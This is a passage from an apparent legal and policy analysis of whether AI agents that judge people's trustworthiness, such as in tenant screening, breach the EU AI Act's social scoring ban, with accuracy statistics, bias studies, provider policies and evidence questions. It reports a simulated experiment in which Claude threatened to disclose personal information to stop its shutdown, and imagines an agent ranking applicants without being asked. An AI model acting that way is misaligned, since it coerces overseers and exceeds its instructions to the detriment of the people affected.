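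Honesty is harder to judge. People are right only about 54% of the time when they try to tell lies from truth, according to research cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). Language models have shown little sign of solving the problem from text. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models given a simple instruction tended to classify statements as true, and on most datasets they did worse than systems trained for the task. The larger models tested, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, were not notably more accurate than smaller ones. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports that the limit on accuracy has persisted.

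The bias towards "true" may arise because the models judge whether a statement is plausible, not whether its author means to deceive. An applicant's invented story about a previous flat may be plausible. An agent could still expose the lie by finding a record that contradicts it, but that would be fact-checking, which these systems do much better than judging character.

### The case against deciding by prediction

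In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations should not usually base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their future. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such applications and examined eight in detail, including the lender Upstart and the hiring platform HireVue. They identify seven flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix, and say developers should have to justify each system before anyone treats it as legitimate.

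Measurement is an especially serious problem for trust scores. Developers cannot train a model directly on a quality like creditworthiness, so they train it to predict something they can record. Upstart uses repayment or future salary, and HireVue uses success in the job after hiring. These measures can differ from the quality they stand for, since a trustworthy person may be badly paid. General trustworthiness is even harder to measure this way.

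A model can also fail on people unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that American courts use to assess defendants before trial. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so the tool led courts to detain too many people. A decision can also help cause the outcome the model predicted. If a landlord demands a larger deposit from a tenant with a low score, the tenant has less money left for rent.

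The best reply is that somebody has to choose a tenant anyway, and a landlord's impression may be no better. This reply works if the model has beaten the landlord's judgement in a test. Amsterdam tried to show that kind of advantage for its welfare model and could not. The reply also assumes that the landlord has to rank people by character, but a landlord could instead check income and references, or choose by lot among those who qualify.

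### When few people cheat

If cheats are rare, even a very accurate system will flag more honest people than cheats. Suppose 10,000 people apply for flats and 100 of them (1%) would cheat their landlord. A system that correctly classifies 90% of each group would flag 90 cheats and 990 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Only about 8% of the 1,080 people flagged would be cheats, so a landlord who rejected everyone flagged would turn away 11 honest people for every cheat.

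Greater accuracy changes this, but it matters a lot which kind of accuracy improves:

| Applicants who would cheat | Cheats caught | Honest people cleared | People flagged | Cheats among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 189 | 48% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 198 | 50% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 110 | 91% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 50% |

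Catching every cheat barely helps, because nearly all the errors are honest people wrongly flagged. Clearing 99% of the honest applicants instead of 90% makes a flag almost six times as likely to be correct. The last row shows that the same system looks far better where cheating is common, so a developer who tests it on a sample with many known cheats will get a misleadingly good result.

The example also assumes a much better system than the specialised loan model, which had an AUC of 0.73. A system that caught 90% of cheats and cleared 90% of honest people would normally have an AUC of at least 0.9. In a real case, reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), the best model classified 90% of loan applications correctly, yet only 28% of those it marked as high-risk were bad loans. A second model was 89% accurate but caught only 16%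 of the bad loans. Both models had high accuracy largely because most borrowers repay.

Linking accounts involves the same arithmetic. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, a version of their system could find about 9% of those accounts, with 90% of its matches right. But they had only 5,000 test profiles without a matching account. A test of that size could easily show no false matches even if the system wrongly matched one such person in 10,000. At that error rate, only about 8% of the matches in their scenario would be right.

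A weak flag can still be useful. In the example, a flagged applicant is eight times as likely to cheat as the average applicant, which may justify calling a previous landlord. It does not justify refusing the applicant, since 92% of the people flagged are honest. If many landlords use the same model on the same data, the honest applicants it flags may be rejected everywhere they apply.

### Bias in judgements of people

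An AI system can use someone's nationality even if it is left out of their file. In the test by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly inferred place of birth for 93% of the labels, and anonymising tools missed clues such as regional slang. When a model reads a person's posts, their dialect may affect its answer even if the user asks only about reliability.

Features that improve a forecast can have the same effect. A lender that counts misspelt words may penalise people who are dyslexic or writing in a second language, although the count is no evidence of whether they intend to repay. Models can also fill gaps in a person's data with assumptions about their group. *The Personalization Mirage* classifies models' claims about users and includes a separate category for stereotypes. People with short records are more exposed to such guesses.

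The tests of welfare models in Amsterdam and Sweden measured bias by comparing how often honest people in different groups were flagged. Even a gap that looks small matters. If a system clears 90% of honest applicants from one group and 85% from another, honest people in the second group are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged.

A general-purpose model is harder to test in this way, because it judges people on request and often nobody records the outcome. Researchers can instead describe the same person several times, changing one characteristic. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) had five language models give trust scores to people in a series of scenarios, while varying their gender, religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) and age (20, 40 or 60). It also varied how trustworthy each person appeared, to separate the effect of conduct from that of identity.

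The same method would work for names, dialects and nationalities. Because the people are invented, the method cannot show whether a model's scores are accurate, and a model that treats every group alike could still be wrong about most individuals.

### What current agents can reach

By late 2026, consumer agents can search the web, read pages and images, remember earlier conversations, and work in email and other accounts the user links. A landlord's agent can combine an applicant's public posts with the landlord's correspondence, such as a letter from a previous landlord. It normally cannot open the applicant's bank account or private messages unless the applicant grants access, but a landlord with many applicants may be able to insist on that.

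The accuracy tests by Chen and Lermen and their colleagues cover material on the public web. Linked accounts could make an agent's answer much better, mainly because the agent would have to infer less. For example, three years of bank statements show directly whether someone paid the rent, which the agent would have to guess from forum posts.

An agent can also ask people questions. Staab and colleagues simulated conversations in which a GPT-4 chatbot tried to learn where someone lived, their age and their sex while appearing to make small talk. Another AI system played this person and was instructed not to reveal these details, but the chatbot still inferred 59% of them correctly. Real people might be more or less guarded.

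Whether an assistant agrees to profile someone has depended as much on the product as on the model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in its deep research mode but none when it used ordinary search with reasoning. It refused about 3% of requests inside the purpose-built agent. Some other models refused most requests without web access and none in their ordinary search mode. Newer models may behave differently.

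These studies show that agents can assemble a detailed and mostly accurate profile of someone with a large public record, and can often find that person's other accounts. None of them tested whether an agent can tell from such a profile if the person will pay the rent. To test that, researchers would have to record an agent's verdicts before tenancies began and compare them with what the tenants did, including some the agent had advised against. Ordinary use won't produce that evidence, because a landlord who follows the advice never learns how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

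## Does the EU ban cover a general-purpose agent that assesses a person?

The EU ban probably prohibits a company from turning someone away because a general-purpose agent judged their character using information from unrelated parts of their life. It is much less clear whether the agent's provider also breaks the ban.

In a hypothetical case, a letting company asks a general-purpose AI agent whether an applicant for a flat is reliable. In a few minutes the agent reads ten years of posts, reviews and public records, then answers in one paragraph without a numerical score. It reports that the applicant changes jobs often, has quarrelled publicly with two restaurants, paid a phone bill only after a court order and once asked in a forum how to leave a lease early. It ends with "I would be cautious", and the company refuses the applicant.

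This case easily meets some conditions of the ban. The agent counts as an AI system, as agents typically do according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, because they contain a general-purpose model and usually have some form of interface. The company is the deployer, and the judgement concerns the applicant's behaviour and reliability. Terms of use that forbid tenant screening would not help the company, because the Commission counts any misuse of a system as "use", whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

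### Is a paragraph a score?

The AI Act does not define "social score", and the European Commission lists numbers, rankings and labels only as examples, so a written paragraph could count as one. The agent's phrase "I would be cautious" also works as a label, since it separates this applicant from those the agent has no reservations about. If the company asks about twenty applicants and invites the five with the most favourable answers, it is using the paragraphs as a ranking.

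The agent's paragraph could count as social scoring without stating a probability. The company could object that the Commission elsewhere describes AI-based social scoring as a "probabilistic value" and a prognosis. But that passage only distinguishes AI scores from the stars that passengers give a driver, and a warning to be cautious is a prognosis even without a number. If the law required a number, a company could avoid the ban by telling its agent to leave it out.

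The case is harder if the agent gives no verdict. Suppose the company asks only what public information exists about the applicant, and the agent returns a list of links in date order. An employee then reads them and decides. The agent has arguably not evaluated anyone, although the employee may learn the same facts and refuse the same person. A list of only damaging items would be different, because choosing them from ten years of material involves a judgement.

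Whether the ban applies may therefore depend partly on how an employee phrases a question. This is a gap, but the difference between the two answers matters. Someone who opens the original posts can notice that one was a joke or that another came from a different person with the same name, which is impossible from reading only "I would be cautious".

### One query over ten years of data

The ban applies only to evaluating or classifying people "over a certain period of time". An agent that takes a few minutes to assess someone from ten years of posts would meet this condition if the phrase refers to the period the data covers, but not if it refers to how long the evaluation lasts.

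The company has reasonable arguments for the second reading. The word order favours it, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly. Unlike a single check, a permanent score also forces people who know about it to behave with it in mind every day. This kind of social control is one of the harms the ban is meant to prevent.

The Commission, like FPF, nevertheless applies the words to the data, so a one-time rating falls outside the ban only if its data come from one very specific context. The letting company's check happened once, but it used data from many contexts.

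Agents make this reading more important. An agent can reread a person's whole record whenever someone asks, so a company can delete every answer and still get an up-to-date judgement next month. If the evaluation itself had to last, that company would escape the ban and a competitor that stored the same judgements in a database would not, even though applicants would be no better off with the first company. The argument about social control is also weaker once people know that any letting company can have ten years of their posts read in minutes. They then have to watch what they write, much as they would under a permanent score.

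A company that repeats the check each year before renewing a lease would meet the condition under either reading, but a company whose agent looks only at last month's reference from a previous landlord probably wouldn't meet it under either.

### Which records come from an unrelated context?

The agent's sources differ in how closely they relate to renting a flat. The table applies the Commission's approach to them and adds one record that the agent did not find, a court judgment for unpaid rent:

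| Record | Connection with being a good tenant | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment for unpaid rent | Direct | Related |
| Court order over a phone bill | Shows how the applicant treated another debt | Open to dispute |
| Forum question about leaving a lease | Concerns renting, but asking for legal advice is not misconduct | Open to dispute |
| Frequent job changes, taken from posts | May affect income, which payslips would show better | Open to dispute |
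| Angry restaurant reviews | None apparent | Unrelated |

The restaurant reviews alone create a problem, because adding relevant data does not make irrelevant data acceptable. It would not matter that the reviews are public, because the ban depends on where the data were originally generated or collected and has no exception for public information. A letting company is much less powerful than the government in the European Commission's example of a general citizen score, but it too uses online activity to decide who gets a flat.

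The company could reply that the agent read the reviews but gave them no weight. That is hard to believe here, because the paragraph mentions them. Even if the agent had left them out, they could have influenced the tone of its answer.

The company could also argue for the broad, financial idea of context that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised, which would make the phone bill related to rent. Even that context would be hard to extend to a complaint about a cold meal.

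Agents can also mix contexts in less visible ways. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act does not adequately protect the norms attached to personal data when agents work across people's personal and professional lives. Suppose the letting company's agent also handles its email and finds that the applicant once complained to the company on a friend's behalf. The complaint could influence the judgement even though no one went looking for it.

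The letting company has less legal guidance than a bank, because the EU's rules on data for consumer credit do not cover landlords. Respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation also noted that the list of high-risk systems does not clearly include tenant screening. The Commission left many such points to its guidelines on high-risk systems and said the AI Office would monitor the area. If tenant screening is not high-risk, the ban will be the AI Act's main limit on how the company may use the agent's judgement.

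Even if a court considered all the records related, the refusal could still be unjustified or disproportionate. A company has a legitimate interest in tenants who pay, so refusing someone over recent, serious rent arrears could be proportionate. Refusing someone over a settled phone bill from years ago would be harder to defend. Asking a legal question in a forum is not misbehaviour. If the agent has confused the applicant with someone else, the refusal punishes the applicant for another person's behaviour.

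### Did the answer cause the refusal?

The ban applies only if the paragraph played a sufficiently important role in the refusal. One way to test this is to ask whether the company would have accepted an applicant with the same income and references but a favourable paragraph from the agent. If so, the paragraph made the difference. It made no difference if the applicant's income was below the company's fixed minimum, because the company would have refused anyway.

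The ban could still apply, because the European Commission says it also covers systems that are merely capable of leading to harmful treatment. A company that asks its agent the same question about every applicant could therefore break the ban through its general practice, even if this applicant was too poor to get the flat anyway.

On the Commission's reading, the letting company probably broke the ban. Its best defence is the time condition. If a court applied that condition to the evaluation, it would have to clear the company, however unfair the refusal was.

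### A room in a private home

If a homeowner asks the same agent the same question about a possible lodger, the exemption for personal use may not apply, because rent is a regular economic benefit. The homeowner could argue that letting one room once is a single transaction paid for in instalments. Tenants who look for a flatmate to share the rent have a better claim to the exemption, since they save money but earn none.

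The exemption does not cover the agent's provider, or a letting company that gets a friend to run the check for it. A rejected lodger may lose as much as a rejected tenant, but any protection the ban gives lodgers in private homes has to come through the provider.

### An agent that checks people unasked

An agent might also judge people without being asked. Suppose the letting company tells its agent only to arrange viewings. To avoid wasting the company's time, the agent looks up everyone who has written in and offers the last slots to those it considers unreliable, and the flat is let before they can view it. The company never refused them and may not know that the agent ranked anyone.

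*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to emails in a simulated office. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows that an agent can take personal details from one context and use them in another without being instructed to, though a simulation is weak evidence of how often agents misuse information.

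A ranking can be a score, and a late viewing is unfavourable treatment. The company is still the deployer because it took responsibility for whether and how to use the agent. But the ban concerns AI systems "for the evaluation or classification" of people, which the European Commission reads as covering systems intended or used for that purpose. The company could argue that it used the agent for scheduling.

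A court might accept this the first time, but not after a rejected applicant had complained and the company had changed nothing. The provider would be in a weaker position than the company from the start, because the Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to "behave" in a prohibited way or that users are likely to misuse. If no user asked for the ranking, the provider cannot blame a user for it.

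### Many companies, one applicant

Suppose every letting company in a city uses an agent, and every company refuses the same applicant. The companies have no central database and have not told each other about the applicant. The applicant still cannot rent a flat, much as if the city had given them a low score.

Shared technology makes it more likely that several companies will wrongly reject the same person. If three companies each run a check that wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one honest applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model, and it always gives the same answer about the same person, all three will reject one in ten.

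The ban applies to each company separately, so each can argue that refusing an applicant is a mild measure because the person can try elsewhere. Authorities consider how severely the applicant is affected when they assess proportionality, so they could take into account that the applicant has nowhere else to try. But a small company may not know what its competitors' agents have concluded, and it would be odd if its refusal became illegal because of theirs.

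The case is simpler if one company's agent passes its judgement to another company's agent, because using someone else's score does not exempt a company from the ban. None of the European Commission's examples involves many separate users independently reaching the same judgement.

A company might also divide the work within its own office, so that one agent searches for posts, another summarises them and a third ranks the applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of a single system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The draft covers only high-risk classification, but the same reasoning would suit the ban, which suggests that dividing the work would not avoid it. Under that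 reasoning, thirty independent companies would still count as separate scorers, even if they all bought the same assistant.

*Regulating AI Agents* calls the general difficulty the "many-hands problem". The Act assigns duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, and assumes that their roles are clearly separate. With agents, the provider does not know how each company will use the product, and each company knows little about how the model works. In the city example, the provider might be the only one able to see that its product keeps turning away the same person, and it would have to examine its customers' queries to do so.

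### Does better prediction weaken the ban?

The letting company might defend its use of restaurant reviews by showing that they predict missed rent. The European Commission asks whether data have an "apparent connection" with the purpose of an evaluation, and a company with enough records can find connections almost anywhere. Suppose that 4% of all tenants miss a payment in their first year, but 6% of those who often post after midnight do. Posting times would then be statistically relevant to letting flats. More capable AI will find more patterns like this, so companies will be able to call more kinds of data relevant.

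If the company asks why posting times matter, an agent can also offer a reason, such as that late nights suggest noise, irregular work or poor planning. This makes the connection seem apparent, whether or not that reason influenced the model's judgement.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that AI in law should be justifiable, not just explainable. By that standard, the company would have to show that it was entitled to hold applicants' posting times against them, as well as tell them why the agent distrusted them. The paper also describes social scoring as "methodologically similar" to AI credit scoring, which can involve analysing borrowers' social networks. If the methods are alike, technique alone cannot determine whether scoring is legal.

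The best reply to the relevance argument is that the ban also depends on context and fairness. A restaurant review was written as a comment on a meal, and predicting missed rent well doesn't change that. Under the half of the ban on disproportionate treatment, the way people are treated must be proportionate to what they did, not to their statistical risk. Posting at night is not misconduct, and 94% of the people who do it in the example pay on time, so refusing them all would punish many people for a harmless habit.

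The Act's wording supports this reply better than the European Commission's Guidelines do. The Guidelines let companies that check for fraud use sources that are "objectively relevant" to the risk, and a statistician could say that any data that improve the prediction are objectively relevant. The Guidelines also say that using unrelated data usually goes against people's reasonable expectations. If tenants come to assume that AI agents read their posts, a company can argue that its check meets those expectations, though a court could answer that people don't have to accept a practice because they expect it.

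To rely on the relevance argument, the letting company would also have to show that restaurant reviews predict how tenants behave. Researchers have not yet tested whether AI agents can predict how someone will behave as a tenant from that person's public record.

Arguably, the ban also applies more often to more capable systems. The Commission says that organisations mostly gather data on social behaviour from different sources and combine them, sometimes while tracking people, and calls this "dataveillance". An agent that collects ten years of posts, reviews and records fits this description almost exactly, unlike a traditional tenant check that looks at a credit file and the last few rent payments. Each extra source makes it easier to show that the data cover a period of time and that some of them come from an unrelated context.

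A more capable agent can follow an instruction to look only for court judgments about rent and ignore everything else. A company that asks such an agent for a general verdict instead will therefore find it harder to argue that it needed the restaurant reviews.

As AI improves, more checks on people therefore fit the ban's description, but companies also have more reasons to call their data relevant. Those reasons matter only if authorities accept that data is relevant because it helps predict an outcome, and the text of the Act gives them good grounds to reject that argument.

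### What does the agent's provider have to do?

The bans also apply to systems that can serve many purposes, according to paragraphs 39 to 41 of the European Commission's Guidelines, and each party should take the measures it is best placed to take. The Commission expects providers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or to be directly used, in a prohibited way. Providers should build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude prohibited uses in their terms and tell deployers how to use the system properly. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

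In the letting case, a provider could train its agent to refuse to rate a tenant's character, or to ask what the rating is for. The agent could offer to check only records about earlier tenancies, or give sources without a verdict. Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that refusals are technically possible. But a blanket refusal would also block legitimate requests, such as one to confirm that a reference comes from a real landlord.

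The Commission is more lenient where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, since the provider may have few technical options and may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions on use. For example, employers may not use a general-purpose system to recognise their staff's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but the provider cannot always know where a customer will use the system. The provider should still act if it learns of misuse, for example from a report. It may also monitor for misuse, as long as this does not become general surveillance of its customers.

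The Commission's footnote to that passage lists the bans in points (d) to (h) of Article 5(1), but not the ban on social scoring in point (c). The Act's wording, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, helps to explain the omission, because points (d) to (g) prohibit putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and point (c) does not contain that phrase. The provider of a general agent therefore seems to face the stricter expectations for scoring.

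But the reason for leniency also applies to scoring. A letting company, a journalist checking a source or someone about to go on a date might ask "Is this person reliable?", and the agent may not be able to tell which of them is asking. The Commission introduces its list with "in particular", so a provider could argue that scoring belongs on it too. That argument would justify lighter safeguards, but not leaving them out altogether.

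All these expectations come from non-binding guidelines. The Act itself bans supplying AI systems "for" evaluating people, and a provider can say that its agent is for answering questions. It could cite the definition of "intended purpose", which is based on the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to Wilson Sonsini, the draft guidelines on high-risk systems confirm that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose.

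*Regulating AI Agents* reports that, under the same draft, general-purpose systems will count as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If authorities took the same view of the social scoring ban, a provider that advertised its agent to landlords as a good judge of people could not rely on terms of service that forbid tenant scoring.

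### The contrast with sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers had a similar problem in 2026, when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. An ordinary image generator can make such images even if its provider never meant it to. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch had asked them to define when general image tools fall under the ban. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) proposed that this depend on factors such as a system's functions, objectives and training data, and on whether the provider has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse.

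The new Article 5(1a) does much of this. It covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, if their design, training or capabilities make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lists examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filters, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

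The social scoring ban has no such test:

| Question | Sexual images | Social scoring |
|---|---|---|
| When does supplying a general system break the ban? | Article 5(1a) sets a test | The Act has no specific test |
| Which safeguards count? | The preamble lists examples and a standard | The Guidelines ask for feasible, proportionate ones |
| Must the provider correct misuse? | The system needs safeguards that do so | The Guidelines expect it |
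| Does the ban cover a user's accidental output? | No | The Act does not say |

A provider could argue that lawmakers knew how to ban a general system for lacking safeguards and chose not to do so for scoring. A claimant could answer that Article 5(1a) narrows the image bans by prohibiting the supply of a system "only" in the two cases it describes, and that the scoring ban should be broader because it has no similar limit. The provider has the better argument about supplying agents, because the words "for the evaluation or classification" already limit the scoring ban to systems with a certain purpose. The claimant's argument is more useful against a deployer whose agent, for instance, ranks applicants unasked, because lawmakers expressly protected people who produce a sexual image by accident but not those whose agents score people by accident.

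A test copied from the image ban would fit scoring imperfectly. A filter can often recognise a sexual image when the system produces it, whereas an unfavourable judgement of a person does harm only if someone acts on it, and the provider rarely sees what the user does next. But the legality of a sexual image also depends on context, because the image is legal if the person consents. The European Union still wrote a clearer rule for such images. It expects providers of systems intended to produce them to distribute those systems in a way that lets users reliably collect and demonstrate consent.

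### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission's page on agents says that they are not a separate category and that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The page does not mention social scoring, but it calls the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people "particularly relevant" and says these may require safeguards in an agent's design.

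The scoring ban still applies to agents despite the omission, because the general statement covers every rule for AI systems. The choice of examples is understandable, since an agent that talks to people can manipulate them directly, while a judgement of someone's character harms that person only when somebody acts on it. But a provider that used this page to decide which safeguards to build might overlook scoring.

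The European Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Its AI Office is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Commission's first annual review of the bans, published in May 2026, identified sexual deepfakes as a possible gap but did not discuss agents that score people. The review relied partly on a database of reported AI incidents, most of them taken from the media. That database is unlikely to include cases where a tenant is refused and never learns that an AI agent read their posts.

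## Could a banned assessment by an agent be detected and proved?

The full conversation between a letting company and its AI agent could often be used to prove a banned assessment, but the rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing that the conversation took place. Even if the EU ban applies to the company that refused an applicant after its agent advised caution, the applicant, or an authority acting on a complaint, still needs evidence.

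### What a chat leaves behind

A purpose-built scoring system is hard to hide. In the European Commission's hypothetical example, a municipality has a database of library, rubbish and tax records, a program that weights them, a list of every resident's score and a contract that describes what the software is for. The municipality needs most of these to run the system, and an inspector can ask for each of them.

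The letting company needs none of them. Its contract is for a general assistant that also writes its emails. The weights are inside a model that another company trained, and the data stay on the websites where the agent found them. Only the conversation is specific to the applicant. It may be stored in the company's account, on the provider's servers or both, and the company can delete its own copy in seconds. The best evidence may be an ordinary office record, such as an email to the flat's owner into which an employee pasted the agent's paragraph.

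Providers keep some records. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the August 2026 terms of Meta's model service for developers. Under those terms, Meta's usage data include timestamps and the sequence of an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other programs, such as a web search. This log could show that an agent made a series of searches an hour before a refusal, though not necessarily whom it searched for. Meta also keeps questions and answers as needed for purposes such as detecting misuse, but the retention clause sets no number of days, so an applicant cannot count on a particular conversation still being there.

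Even a complete log would show only which pages the agent opened, not which ones affected its answer. Investigators could test that by running the agent again on the saved pages, 100 times with the applicant's angry restaurant reviews and 100 times without them. If it advises caution 80 times with the reviews and 30 times without, the reviews clearly matter. If it does so 80 times with them and 78 times without, they probably made little difference. The same comparison would give the applicant the sort of explanation that the Court of Justice described in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

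The test needs the original pages, the original question and the same version of the model. By the time an authority investigates, the applicant may have deleted the reviews and the provider may have replaced the model. A rerun in a different setting is weaker evidence, because the setting can greatly change how an agent behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

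*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that occasional inspections do not give regulators the tools to oversee agents. This is a particular problem for scoring on request, because an inspector can find the municipality's scoring system on any day but at the letting company will find only the chats it has kept.

### What the applicant has to find out

The applicant has to learn that the company used an agent, what the agent read, and how much its answer affected the decision. Different laws help with each, and the most useful provisions for now are in the GDPR.

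Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company that obtains someone's personal data from another source to tell that person within a month. The notice must cover the purpose, the kinds of data and the source, including whether the source was public. The letting company should therefore have told the applicant that it had collected their posts. If it did not, that is a separate violation and probably easier to prove than social scoring, but an applicant who receives no notice has no particular reason to complain.

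An applicant who suspects an assessment can make an access request under Article 15. The company has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complicated. It must hand over the personal data it holds on the applicant and any available information about their source. A saved paragraph about the applicant's character is personal data, so the applicant should receive it. The request should normally go to the letting company, since providers often handle business customers' data only on the customers' behalf. Meta describes itself as this kind of "processor" for its standard service.

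An access request can only produce records that still exist. Under data protection law, companies should not keep personal data longer than they need it, or merely in case someone asks for access. A company that deletes its chats every week can present this as good privacy practice, even though the deletion also destroys the evidence.

The hardest fact to establish is how much the agent's answer influenced the decision. The right to an explanation of an automated decision helps if the employee simply followed the agent. If the employee says they read the answer but decided for themselves, the company will argue that no automated decision took place. The applicant would then need evidence such as internal messages, a witness or a pattern across many refusals.

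The AI Act adds stronger duties, but only for high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether tenant screening will count as high-risk.

| Duty | What it could reveal | Main limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR notice | That the company collected data elsewhere, and from what kind of source | The applicant depends on the company to send it | Since 2018 |
| GDPR access request | The stored answer, the stored posts and their source | Covers only data that still exist | Since 2018 |
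| GDPR explanation | How the data led to the result | Contested if a person made the decision | Since 2018 |
| AI Act notice to people affected | That an AI system made or helped to make the decision | High-risk systems only | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act logs | When and how the system operated | High-risk systems only; written for supervisors, not applicants | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | High-risk systems only | Of little use before 2 December 2027 |

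The explanation under the AI Act would fill the largest gap, because it covers decisions in which a person took part. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, but these would be of limited help because the Act requires only a record of events, which need not include the text of every answer.

A company that builds a tenant-screening product on someone else's model may have to set up this logging itself. The French model developer Mistral AI states in its *Additional Terms* (2025) that it supplies no high-risk systems and is not the provider of products that customers build with its models. But it promises reasonable information to customers who turn one of its systems into a high-risk one.

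The applicant first has to know enough to complain. If an authority then takes up the case, the applicant's position improves, because the authority can demand documents and the Commission expects the company to justify its scoring.

### The providers' own rules

The company that runs the agent may be the only outsider that sees both the question and the answer, so it could block banned assessments. Most large providers have rules that customers must accept.

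Only two of the policies compared here explicitly restrict rating people: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Social scoring does not appear in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), in Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) or in Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older model that users can download.

| Policy | On rating or profiling people | On decisions about housing |
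|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans classifying people by behaviour or traits, "including social scoring, profiling" | A person must review high-stakes actions |
| Anthropic | Bans trustworthiness ratings "without notification or their consent" | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant must be told about the AI |
| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Harmful automated decisions need human supervision |
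| Mistral AI | Bans content that invades privacy | No specific rule |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Bans inferring sensitive information without legally required consent | Bans discrimination and other unlawful conduct |

OpenAI's rule is wider than the EU ban because it applies even if nobody is treated worse. Read literally, it would stop a manager from asking for help with a staff appraisal. Yet the same policy allows high-stakes actions in housing and employment after human review, and choosing a tenant seems to require evaluating applicants. These two parts of the policy are consistent only if customers may assess things like income and references but not behaviour or personal traits. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page, describes the narrower EU ban, so a letting company could easily take the page as the full rule.

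Anthropic's ban on trust ratings is most naturally read as allowing them if people are notified, so a company could add a line to its application form and then rate everyone who applies. The EU ban has no exception for notice or consent. The company could therefore still break Anthropic's separate rule against illegal use, but it would not learn this from the clause on ratings.

The housing rule is more useful to the applicant. A customer who uses Anthropic's models to approve, reject or rank rental applications must clearly tell applicants that AI produced the recommendation. This would reveal the first of the missing facts without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk duties. But Anthropic exempts internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. A company that asks for a summary of ten years of posts and draws its own conclusion could argue that it does not have to tell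 the applicant. The applicant is not a party to the contract, so enforcement is up to Anthropic.

Google's rule depends on human supervision, and an employee who reads the paragraph and clicks "refuse" arguably provides it. That review would not necessarily satisfy the EU ban. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

The rules change often. An automated summary by ConductAtlas of the newer version of Mistral AI's policy, dated June 2026, mentions no ban on social scoring. For Meta's own assistant, The Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported that Meta had deleted a social scoring clause, along with five others based on the EU bans, from its worldwide terms of service. In the following issue, The Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* reported that Meta had added such bans to its worldwide acceptable use policy.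 If both reports are right, Meta moved the rule to the acceptable use policy, and a customer who read only the terms of service would miss it.

All these providers prohibit illegal use, so a policy that does not mention social scoring still does not permit it. But a general rule against breaking the law is little help to a letting company that does not realise its question raises a legal problem.

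### Do models refuse to rate people?

If a model refused to judge a tenant's character, there would be no banned assessment to prove, but the available tests suggest that refusals are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues asked for profiles of academics, refusals varied by product, and other researchers have obtained trust scores for invented people from several models. Neither study tested a request from a letting company about a real applicant.

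Safety tests tend to focus on dangers other than social scoring. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on risks covered by the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Overall scores range from 17.9 for Mistral to 73.5 for Anthropic. Its benchmarks include requests for help with chemical or biological attacks, requests for hacking tools, and questions about whether the model wants power. One benchmark measures whether a model agrees to help, not whether it could complete the task. The scores cannot be read as refusal rates for social scoring, because a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may still write "I would be cautious" about a tenant.

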